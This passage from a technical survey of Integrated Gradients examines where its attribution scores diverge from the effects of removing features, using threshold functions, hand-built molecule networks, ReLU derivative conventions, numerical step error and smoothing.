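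with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero. Let $s = 4x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The output is 0 while $s$ is negative, equals $s$ between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. With each feature either off (0) or on (1), there are four possible inputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $s$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

On these four inputs, the output always equals $x_1$, so switching $x_2$ on or off never changes it. The removal effects, insertion effects and Shapley values are therefore all (1, 0), and the function has no interaction on these inputs.

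The joint path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $s = 5\alpha - 1$:

| Part of the path | Output | Derivative for $x_1$ | Derivative for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4 | rises from 0 to 1 | 4 | 1 |
| $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The middle part covers a fifth of the path, so the IG scores are 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The second feature gets a fifth of the credit, even though removing it has no effect.

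This is because $x_2$ affects the output at some partial inputs. At (0.3, 0.3) the output is 0.5, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 0.2. But removing $x_2$ from the actual input leaves $x_1$ at 1, so $s$ falls only from 4 to 3 and the output stays at its upper level.

Whether the score of 0.2 is useful depends on what the partial inputs represent. If the features record whether two words are present, no text corresponds to (0.3, 0.3). If they are the brightness of two pixels, (0.3, 0.3) is a darker picture, and the score reflects how the network responds to such pictures. The score doesn't predict the effect of removing $x_2$ from the input (1, 1) in either case. The axiom that assigns zero to irrelevant features doesn't help, because it applies only if the function ignores $x_2$ on every input, including the partial ones.

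More features of this kind can together receive a larger share of the credit. Suppose $m$ features each have a weight of 1, $x_1$ has a weight of $m + 1$, and we subtract $m$ instead of 1. The output still equals $x_1$ when each feature is either on or off. On the joint path, however, IG gives $x_1$ a score of $(m+1)/(2m+1)$ and divides the rest among the others. With 100 such features, they together receive almost half of the credit, although switching any combination of them on or off doesn't change the output.

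In these examples $x_1$ still ranks first, but lower ranks can be wrong. If we add a separate term $0.1\,x_3$ to the two-feature function, with $x_3 = 1$, IG gives 0.2 to $x_2$ and 0.1 to $x_3$, even though removing $x_2$ changes nothing and removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.1.

Giving some parts of the path more weight doesn't remove the disagreement. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a general form of IG that multiplies the gradient at each point by a weight $g(\alpha)$. In the two-feature example, every non-zero gradient on the path is (4, 1), so $x_1$ gets four times the score of $x_2$ whatever the weights. Smoothing the kinks wouldn't help much either, because the disagreement comes from the whole stretch between them, not from the derivative at the kinks.

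### Hand-built networks for molecules

The same mechanism appears in networks that process real molecules. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 graph neural networks, setting all the weights by hand so that each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. A graph neural network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and each layer updates an atom's numbers using messages from its neighbours. The researchers tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it, and found no errors.

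They tried two ways of combining the atoms' numbers into one output. In both, the network first computes a number $p_v$ for each atom $v$, which is positive only if the atom has all the required properties. The first readout takes the maximum of these numbers. The second is smoother in the sense that it has no maximum over atoms:

$$r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1 - \prod_v \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_v)\Bigr)$$

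This output is 1 if $p_v$ reaches 1 for any atom and 0 if $p_v$ is zero for every atom.

Because the researchers know each network's rule, they know which atoms an attribution should rank highest. With the second readout, this standard matches the effect of removing single atoms if the motif occurs once in the molecule. Setting any motif atom's features to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, while zeroing any other atom has no effect. If the molecule contains two separate copies of the motif, removing one atom has no effect because the other copy remains, so the standard corresponds to removing all the motif atoms together. IG used the same all-zero baseline, so its errors don't come from a mismatch between its baseline and the replacement value.

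The table gives the average AUROC over the 14 networks for separating the motif's atoms from the others. Random scores would achieve 0.5.

| Method | Maximum | Second readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |

With the second readout, the output has levelled off at 1 by the time the path reaches the actual input, so the gradient there is zero for every atom. IG avoids this problem because its path starts below the threshold. With the maximum, the gradient reaches only one copy of a repeated motif. IG ranked all motif atoms above all non-motif atoms in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 networks with the second readout. It did so for only one network with the maximum.

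The remaining errors with the second readout resemble the score of $x_2$ in the threshold example. In one molecule, a carbon outside the motif scored higher than a nitrogen group inside it. Matuszek and colleagues gradually changed the carbon's features from zero to their actual values while keeping the rest of the molecule intact, and the output never changed. On the joint path, however, all the atoms are only partly present. Near the threshold, the carbon raises the activation of a neighbouring atom, which raises the output. IG adds up the gradients along this path, so it attributes part of the output to the carbon.

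Such errors were most frequent for the network that detects what the researchers call Pattern 4. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in 964 of 1,137 molecules and failed in the other 173, or about 15%. Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen atom, which has three carbon neighbours in some molecules and four in others, and the network has a separate circuit for each case. One unit detects a fourth carbon by adding up the messages from the neighbours and subtracting 3. Each message is a product of three numbers, one each for the sender, the receiver and the bond. The path multiplies all three by $\alpha$, so with four carbons the unit computes

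$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

This unit stays off until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, each of the four carbons raises the unit's activation, including one outside the motif. Units in later layers must also switch on before this carbon can affect the output. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues traced, the carbon's gradient jumped at about $\alpha = 0.96$ and peaked near 0.98. That short stretch was enough for the carbon to outrank two atoms of the motif.

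Removing this carbon doesn't change the output, because the circuit for three carbons takes over. Removing it only partway drops the output to zero, probably because a partly present fourth carbon disables the original circuit before the three-carbon circuit is fully active. The one-feature path therefore also crosses kinks, but the output is the same at both ends, so the changes along the path cancel and the integral is zero.

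Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to mislead IG. It detects Pattern 12, a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. The original version had one layer, and IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules. The new version had six layers, most of which pass a signal on only if the atom has a neighbour. Every atom that could matter in these molecules has a neighbour, so this condition never affects the decision. On partial inputs, though, it makes the output depend on atoms outside the motif. For the new version, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, although the average AUROC was still 0.97.

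The two versions give identical outputs for real molecules, but IG scores them differently. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the versions give different outputs for partial molecules, which exist only on the path. No experiment that removes whole atoms could distinguish the two versions, so if we want to predict the effects of removing whole atoms, the difference between their IG scores is error.

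Matuszek and colleagues stress that their networks show that such failures can occur and why, but not how common they are in trained networks. They also warn against using the benchmark to rank attribution methods. In another hand-built network with a more standard architecture, IG's average AUROC was only 0.71, partly for a different reason. That network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, which is the same as the baseline, so IG always gives oxygen an attribution of zero.

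### Flat stretches of the path

In the threshold example, all the credit comes from the short stretch where the output rises. People had often recommended IG because it collects gradients from before the output levels off, or saturates. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether those gradients dominate the scores in image classifiers. They found that much of the credit can come from stretches where the output barely changes.

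They split the path at the point $\alpha^*$ where the class's logit first reached 90% of its total change, and computed the IG integral separately on each side. By completeness, the scores from the first part sum to 90% of the change in output, and those from the second part sum to the remaining 10%. The experiment used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, three networks and a baseline of zero.

| Network | Average $\alpha^*$ | Size of late scores relative to early scores |
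|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The late scores were larger than the early ones in all three networks, measured by the square root of the sum of squared scores, although they accounted for only a tenth of the change in output. Full IG also resembled the late scores more closely than the early ones.

This is possible because the output can stay constant along a stretch of the path that isn't in a flat region. The partial derivatives there can be large and cancel in the sum, whereas in a flat region they are all zero and add nothing to any score. Miglani and colleagues measured smaller gradients after $\alpha^*$ than during the steep rise, but the gradients stayed well above zero and the late part of the path was usually longer.

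Miglani and colleagues tested whether the late scores were useful by replacing pixels with zero, 10% of the image at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. They then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means that the ranking separates influential pixels from the rest more clearly.

| Network | Early part only | Late part only | Full IG |
|---|---|---|---|
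| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

The early scores did best every time and changed less when the researchers slightly perturbed the image. This is fairly good evidence that the late scores were mostly noise for ranking large groups of pixels. It is weaker evidence about removing a single pixel, because each step of the test replaced a tenth of the image.

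Discarding the flat stretch isn't always an improvement. For $x_1 - x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output is 0 along the entire path, so the whole path is flat. IG still gives 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, which exactly match the removal effects. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path, and comparing full IG with the early part if the flat stretch contributes heavily. They also note that the choice of output matters. If IG explains the probability instead of the logit, the gradient of the probability with respect to the class's own logit shrinks as the probability approaches 1, which can reduce the late contribution.

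### Baseline and input in the same flat region

A different objection concerns paths on which every gradient is zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that IG can miss features that clearly influence the output. Their example is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

with the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0). The number inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2 along the path, so the output and gradient are zero throughout, and both IG scores are zero. Yet if $x_1$ increases from 0 to 2.1, the output rises to 0.1. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that IG has failed to detect the feature's influence.

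But replacing either feature or both with the baseline value of −1 also leaves the output at zero, so IG predicts all three results correctly. Pramanik and colleagues describe a different intervention, which replaces $x_1$ with 2.1 and therefore matches a baseline of (2.1, 0). The path from that baseline crosses the kink, and IG gives $x_1$ a score of −0.1, which equals $f(0, 0) - f(2.1, 0)$. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the baseline and that a path across the kink would give non-zero scores. Their example is therefore a reason to choose the baseline carefully, but it isn't evidence that IG mispredicts the effect of the matching intervention.

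They extend the argument to smooth functions such as $\log(1 + e^z)$, whose gradient is nearly zero when $z$ is far below zero. The same reply applies, because the effect of the replacement is the integral of the gradient along the one-feature path. If the gradient stays tiny along that path, the effect is tiny too, so a large effect requires a step that leaves the nearly flat region.

Their proposed remedy, HETA, relies partly on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which they say remains informative when gradients vanish. In the ReLU example, however, the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero. For the smooth function at $z = -10$, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. HETA also includes a term that masks a word and measures how much the model's predicted distribution changes. This term can detect an effect across a kink, but only because it is itself an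 intervention.

There is a better example for their claim, in which IG does fail although the baseline and input lie in the same flat region. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac12)$$

with the input (1, 1) and zero as both baseline and replacement value. On the joint path, the two features cancel and the number inside the ReLU is always −½, so both IG scores are zero. Removing $x_1$ has no effect. But removing $x_2$ gives $f(1, 0) = ½$, so its removal effect is −½. The feature $x_2$ was suppressing an output that $x_1$ would otherwise have produced. The joint path never reveals this because it weakens both features at the same rate, and a completeness check can't detect the error, since the scores and the change in output both sum to zero.

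## When the path runs along a kink, and other numerical errors

Crossing a kink at isolated points doesn't affect the IG integral, because single points contribute nothing to it. But a straight path can also run along a kink for its whole length, as the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The gradient is then undefined everywhere on the path, though the software still returns a number. Scores can also be inaccurate on ordinary paths if the software evaluates the gradient at too few points.

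### Where the gradient has to exist

Sundararajan and colleagues stated that completeness holds for every function that is differentiable almost everywhere. They specify in a footnote that the function must be continuous and that the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous must have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. They add that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling layers satisfy this condition.

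Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that the condition is too weak, for two reasons. One is that it allows Cantor's staircase, a continuous function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The integral of the derivative is 0, but the output changes by 1. To exclude such functions, they require the function to be Lipschitz, which means that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling always meet this requirement.

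The other reason does affect real networks. A line has measure zero in the space of all inputs, so a set of measure zero can contain an entire path. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is differentiable at almost every point of the plane but at no point of the line $x_1 = x_2$. Lerma and Lucas therefore add the premise that the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path. Completeness then follows, because the output along the path is a Lipschitz function of $\alpha$. Its total change therefore equals the integral of its rate of change, and the chain rule expresses that rate through the gradient wherever the gradient exists. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) includes the same requirement in its definition of a path method.

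### Two programs for one function

Software needs some value for the derivative of a ReLU at zero, and the usual convention is 0. To see what this does to IG, we can write $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a single ReLU in two ways:

$$x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \qquad\qquad x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both expressions are correct for every input. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU's input is always 0, so the software sets the ReLU's gradient to 0. This leaves a gradient of (0, 1) for the expression that starts with $x_2$ and (1, 0) for the one that starts with $x_1$. The computed IG scores are therefore (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the same function. The removal effects are (1, 1) for both expressions.

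The computed scores violate implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues derived from the chain rule. They also pointed out that training can produce different weights for the same function, and that attributions shouldn't depend on which weights it produces. Their derivation fails here because the chain rule requires every derivative to exist, but one is undefined and a value set by convention replaces it.

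One could reply that nothing has really gone wrong, because the minimum has no gradient on this line and any answer would be arbitrary. The reply doesn't work for this network:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

This function equals $x_1 - x_2$ everywhere, so it has no kinks and its gradient is always (1, −1). It meets every premise of Lerma and Lucas's theorem. With a baseline of zero and the input (1, 1), the true IG scores are (1, −1). The removal effects are also (1, −1), since the output is 0 at (1, 1), −1 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0). But both ReLUs receive exactly 0 along the whole path, so the software computes (0, 0) for both the gradient and the IG scores. Conditions on the function are therefore not enough to guarantee correct scores, because the result also depends on how the network computes the function.

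The table gives the IG scores computed with three possible values of the derivative at zero, to show whether a different convention would solve the problem.

| Network | Derivative 0 | Derivative ½ | Derivative 1 | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
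| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 0) | (¾, −¾) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

Setting the derivative at zero to ½ makes the two versions of the minimum agree and gives the right scores for the network with two ReLUs. It fails on the last network, which applies a ReLU twice in a row to one term. The second ReLU doesn't change the output, so the network still computes $x_1 - x_2$, but the chain rule multiplies the two halves and gets ¼ for that term instead of ½. No single value $c$ for the derivative at zero works for both networks, because the scores are right with two ReLUs only if $2c = 1$ and with three only if $c^2 + c = 1$.

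### Why the completeness check can't detect the error

Every pair of scores in the table sums to the correct change in output, which is 1 for the minimum and 0 for the difference. This is true of any network made of linear layers and ReLUs, whatever the convention.

The convention for a ReLU's derivative at zero affects the integral only if some ReLU's input stays at exactly zero over a stretch of the path. The chain rule multiplies that derivative by the rate at which the ReLU's input changes along the path, which is zero on that stretch. The product is therefore zero under any convention, which is correct because the ReLU's output isn't changing either. The scores of individual features can be wrong, but their errors always cancel in the sum. Ties in max pooling behave the same way. If two entries stay tied along the path, they change at the same rate, so the sum doesn't depend on which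 one receives the gradient.

Adding more points doesn't help either, because they all lie on the same kink. Moving the baseline slightly and recomputing the scores does help. For the network with two ReLUs, a baseline of (0, 0.001) gives scores of (1, −0.999), which are correct for that baseline and very different from the (0, 0) at the original one. For the minimum, a small shift gives almost all the credit to one feature or the other, and averaging over many random shifts gives each feature about ½. If the scores stay near one value whichever way we move the baseline, the original error came from the software's convention, but if they jump between two values, the function itself has a kink there.

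Exact ties would be very unlikely if weights and inputs were random numbers, but some arise from the structure of the data. An edge detector that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour outputs exactly zero where the two are equal, and with a black baseline they stay equal along the whole path. A patch of uniform sky gives the same activation at neighbouring positions, so a max pooling layer must break a tie at every point on the path. The repeated motifs in the hand-built molecule networks of the previous section also produce ties. Low-precision arithmetic creates more by rounding nearby values to the same number. *XU-RS*, whose classifiers set negative intermediate values to zero, acknowledges that an ordinary derivative may not exist at such boundaries and that its gradients there follow the software's rules.

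### Does symmetry single out the straight line?

The minimum's two features are interchangeable, but their computed scores differ. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight path by this same symmetry, claiming that no other single path always treats such features alike.

Lerma and Lucas prove that this is false as stated. Symmetry constrains the path only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value, in which case they have to move together. For any other pair of endpoints, the path may bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for two features between 0 and 1:

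$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

If all features cover the same distance, they have the same exponent and move at the same rate, so the path is straight. Otherwise it curves. For $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 0.5), the curved path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 to each. Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial, and they see no reason to abandon the straight line, which is the simplest choice.

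Lundstrom and colleagues found a more serious gap in the claim that only path methods satisfy the four conditions of the 2017 paper. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that the total cost never falls as demand rises and that no participant's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must allow negative scores. With negative scores allowed, methods whose paths double back also satisfy all four conditions.

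For the function $x_1x_2$, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can go once around the unit square before reaching its end: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1). The score for $x_2$ increases by 1 each time $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is 1, which happens twice. The score for $x_1$ decreases by 1 when $x_1$ falls while $x_2$ is 1, and doesn't change when $x_1$ rises, because $x_2$ is then 0. The final scores are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which sum to 1, as completeness requires. But a negative score for $x_1$ makes no sense, because the function never decreases as $x_1$ increases on this square. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that rules out such scores.

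They also correct the claim that completeness implies sensitivity. A complete method could attribute the whole change in output to a feature whose value did not change. IG avoids this because it multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature.

None of these corrections changes a single IG score, but they weaken the argument that the axioms leave no reasonable alternative to IG.

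### Too few points

So far the integral has been exact. When a computer approximates it, a steep stretch of the path can fall between the points. Consider

$$f(x) = \min(1,\; 100x)$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The derivative is 100 on the first hundredth of the path and 0 on the rest, so the exact IG score is 1, which equals the removal effect. If we divide the path into $m$ equal steps and evaluate the gradient in the middle of each, we get:

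| Steps | Points on the steep stretch | Computed IG |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 149 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 151 | 2 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

With 20 steps, the first point is at 0.025, beyond the kink, so every point misses the steep stretch. Adding steps doesn't improve the estimate steadily, because it jumps whenever another point falls on that stretch. With $m$ steps the error is at most $50/m$, so 1,000 steps guarantee an error of no more than 5%.

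The estimate also depends on where in each step we evaluate the gradient. With 20 steps, using the left end of each step gives 5, because the first point is the baseline, where the slope is 100. Using the right end gives 0, and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the two, gives 2.5.

This error usually shows up in the completeness residual, unlike the error from running along a kink. With 20 midpoint steps, the residual here is −1. But errors in different features can cancel. For $\min(1, 100x_1) - \min(1, 100x_2)$ at (1, 1), the same 20 steps give scores of (0, 0) and a residual of zero, while the true IG scores and the removal effects are (1, −1).

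*XU-RS* warns about such cancellation, and its experiments show that rankings can be stable even when the values are inaccurate. The paper explains a language model's uncertainty about an answer, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, using a version of IG that samples both baselines and points at random. It compares the results of different sampling budgets on four artificial medical questions. With other prompts as baselines, the token rankings had a median correlation of 0.995, but the median residual was 0.065 and the attribution vectors differed by about 16%. With all-zero embeddings as the baseline, the correlation was still 0.984, although the median residual was 0.643. Such scores might be good enough for ordering the tokens, but they aren't accurate enough to predict the size of an effect.

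The researchers also ran IG with many more points and 32-bit precision, using for each question a matched baseline prompt that lacked one informative test result. The largest residual fell to about 0.00001, but this didn't guarantee that the scores measured the intended effect. A baseline prompt must have as many tokens as the original, so the researchers aligned and padded it, then ran it with the original prompt's settings. In one case, the test result lowered the uncertainty by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally. With the prepared baseline, the test result raised the uncertainty by 0.003, and the IG scores summed almost exactly to that number. Comparing the model's outputs on the baseline prompt before and after preparation reveals the problem without any attribution.

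Arithmetic precision can also cause failures. One calculation on Llama-2-7B produced non-finite values in one 16-bit format and ordinary values in another.

### Exact integration

For networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, we can avoid step error altogether. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds every point where a straight path crosses a kink. It works through the network layer by layer. If a ReLU's input goes from $q$ at one end of a segment to $r$ at the other, it crosses zero a fraction $-q/(r - q)$ of the way along, provided this is between 0 and 1. The algorithm splits the segment there and passes the pieces to the next layer, which may split them again. The gradient is constant on each final piece, so one gradient evaluation per piece is enough to compute the integral exactly.

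Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the splitting with a small model that scores loan applicants:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7 \times \text{age} + \text{income} + 3)$$

The applicant is 20 years old with an income of 30 (in thousands of dollars), and expects to be 30 with an income of 50. The number inside the ReLU goes from −1 to 2, so the path crosses the kink a third of the way along. The gradient is (0, 0) before that point and (−1.7, 1) after it. With the earlier situation as the baseline, the exact IG scores are −1.7 × 10 × ⅔ ≈ −11.3 for age and 1 × 20 × ⅔ ≈ 13.3 for income, which sum to the change in output of 2.

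The removal effects are quite different. Resetting only the age to 20 raises the output from 2 to 19, an effect of −17. Resetting only the income to 30 lowers it from 2 to 0, an effect of 2. Exact integration removes the step error but not the disagreement that comes from moving both features at once.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then measured the step error in three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using a black baseline. For each test image, they followed Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to use enough points for the scores to sum approximately to the change in output, and compared the resulting scores with the exact ones. In a separate test, they counted how many points it took to bring the scores within 5% of the exact ones.

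| Network | Error with the recommended number of points | Points for 5%, left ends | Right ends | Trapezoidal | Pieces for exact IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 137 | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 150 | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45.34% | 269 | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

The errors of 24% to 45% are strong evidence that individual scores can be inaccurate even when their sum is close to its target. Using more points reduces these errors and takes much less computation than exact integration. A few hundred points were usually enough even though the paths crossed thousands of kinks, presumably because most kinks changed the gradient only a little. The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points, so they understate how many points the hardest images need.

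Sotoudeh and Thakur also noticed that five points might happen to give an accurate result when four or six would give a poor one. They therefore counted a number of points as sufficient only if the error stayed below 5% with that number and each of the next five numbers. They recommend the trapezoidal rule, which reduced the number of points needed per image by 20–40% on average, though in every network it was less accurate than the simpler rules for some images. More usefully, they advise running the exact method on a set of test images first and using the results to choose the number of points for everyday use.

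ExactLine doesn't help when the path runs along a kink. For the two versions of the minimum, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a single piece, and the software's convention still determines the gradient in its middle. The method also doesn't extend directly to most language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

### Smoothing the kinks

Another remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function that resembles it. The usual choice is softplus:

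$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU. Its derivative rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero for every $\beta$.

Smoothing works well for the simplest networks above. Since $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) - \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(-z) = z$ exactly, the smoothed network with two ReLUs still computes $x_1 - x_2$, and its IG scores are correct. The two versions of the minimum become the same smooth function, with scores of ½ each. But the network that applies a ReLU twice gives (5/6, −5/6) instead of (1, −1), however large $\beta$ is. On the path, the inner softplus outputs $\log(2)/\beta$ instead of 0, and the derivative of the outer softplus at that value is always ⅔. So a smoothed network can give the wrong scores along a kink even when its outputs are almost identical to the original's.

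In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained network without retraining it. They wanted to measure interactions from second derivatives, which are zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network. They also argued that smoothing reduces the number of points needed to approximate the integral. For a single unit $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w \cdot x)$ with $d$ features, they proved that the number of points needed for an error of $\epsilon$ in one IG score grows no faster than $d\beta/\epsilon$.

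The proof uses the fact that the gradient of such a unit only rises or only falls along a straight path. The exact integral therefore lies between the sums taken at the left and right ends of the intervals, and the difference between these sums shrinks as the number of points grows. The resulting upper limit is far too high for large $\beta$. The derivative with respect to feature $i$ always lies between 0 and $w_i$, so with $k$ points the two sums can't differ by more than $|w_i|\,|x_i - x'_i|/k$, even for a ReLU.

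Janizek and colleagues also tested networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, and found that those with smoother activations needed fewer points. The result is only indirect evidence about IG in a trained network, because the networks had random weights and the test measured the error of the interaction scores.

The price of smoothing is that the scores describe a different function. The threshold $\min(1, 100x)$ equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 100x)$, so we can replace its ReLU with softplus and compute IG with the same 20 midpoint steps:

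| Activation | Change in output from 0 to 1 | Computed IG |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 0.1$ | 7.44 | 7.42 |

With $\beta = 10$, the smoothed function is nearly identical to the original, and 20 steps still miss the slope. With $\beta = 0.1$, 20 steps are enough for an accurate integral, and the residual is tiny. But the smoothed function's output changes by 7.44 instead of 1, so the score is accurate only for the smoothed function. We can check for this error by running the interventions on the original network and comparing their effects with the smoothed network's scores.

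Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, study this problem for image classifiers. They point out that many methods smooth the network without saying so. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, which gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. They define the explanation gap between a network $f$ and its smoothed substitute $\tilde f$ as

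$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

The substitute usually can't be accessed directly, so they estimate the gap from how grainy the attribution maps are. They measure graininess by expected frequency, which is high if a map varies sharply from pixel to pixel. The estimated gap is the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient's map. The table gives their results, multiplied by 10,000, for two small networks trained on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. One used ReLUs, and the other used softplus with $\beta = 0.9$ from the start of training.

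| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| IG | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Training with a smooth activation halved the graininess of the plain gradient without creating a gap, because the smooth network itself produced the predictions. This is better than swapping activations after training, but it requires training a new network.

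The gap measures faithfulness to the local gradient, so IG's small gap doesn't show that it predicts the effects of interventions. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, yet it gives the wrong score in the one-input network of the first section, where IG gives the right one by using gradients from elsewhere on the path. The estimate also doesn't depend on where a map places its scores. Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage that shifting a map doesn't change its frequencies, but this means a map shifted to the wrong side of the photograph would have the same estimated gap as the correct map.

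A companion paper, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025), explains why smoothing is common. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variations in a function, and averaging over altered inputs suppresses them. Every method that does both therefore emphasises some band of frequencies, and changing the amount of noise can change which pixels stand out. The paper treats IG as an average over a stretch of the line towards the baseline, and proves that the sign of the average gradient can depend on the length of that stretch. It concludes that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution.

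This dependence on length isn't a problem for predicting interventions. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 1 and the score is 1. With a baseline of −2, the average gradient is −1 and the score is −3. Each score equals the drop in output when the baseline value replaces $x$, and the sign differs because the interventions differ. The paper recommends squaring the gradients before averaging them, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. But a squared score has no sign, so we can't use it to predict whether replacing a feature will raise or lower the output.

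## Experiments on input features

The small functions in the previous sections show how IG can differ from measured effects, but not whether it does so in image classifiers and language models. To find out, researchers need to know what influences a network's output. Some have cut the connections between part of the input and the output, or set all the weights by hand. Others remove inputs from ordinary trained networks and measure how the output changes.

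### Parts of the image that cannot reach the output

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended DiFull, a test they had introduced in 2022. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, but the network processed each photograph separately and computed each class score from only one of them. Changing the other three photographs therefore has no effect on that score.

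For each attribution, they measured what share of the positive scores fell inside the correct photograph. An even spread over the grid would give ¼. They computed 2,000 attributions per method on each network. The plain gradient, gradient times input and IG were all nearly perfect. Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by gradients averaged over the whole image, did worse. When the opposite corner held another photograph of the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted it too.

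The chain rule guarantees this result for gradients, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. The test also does not measure how a method distributes attribution within the right photograph, so a method that gave every pixel there the same score would pass.

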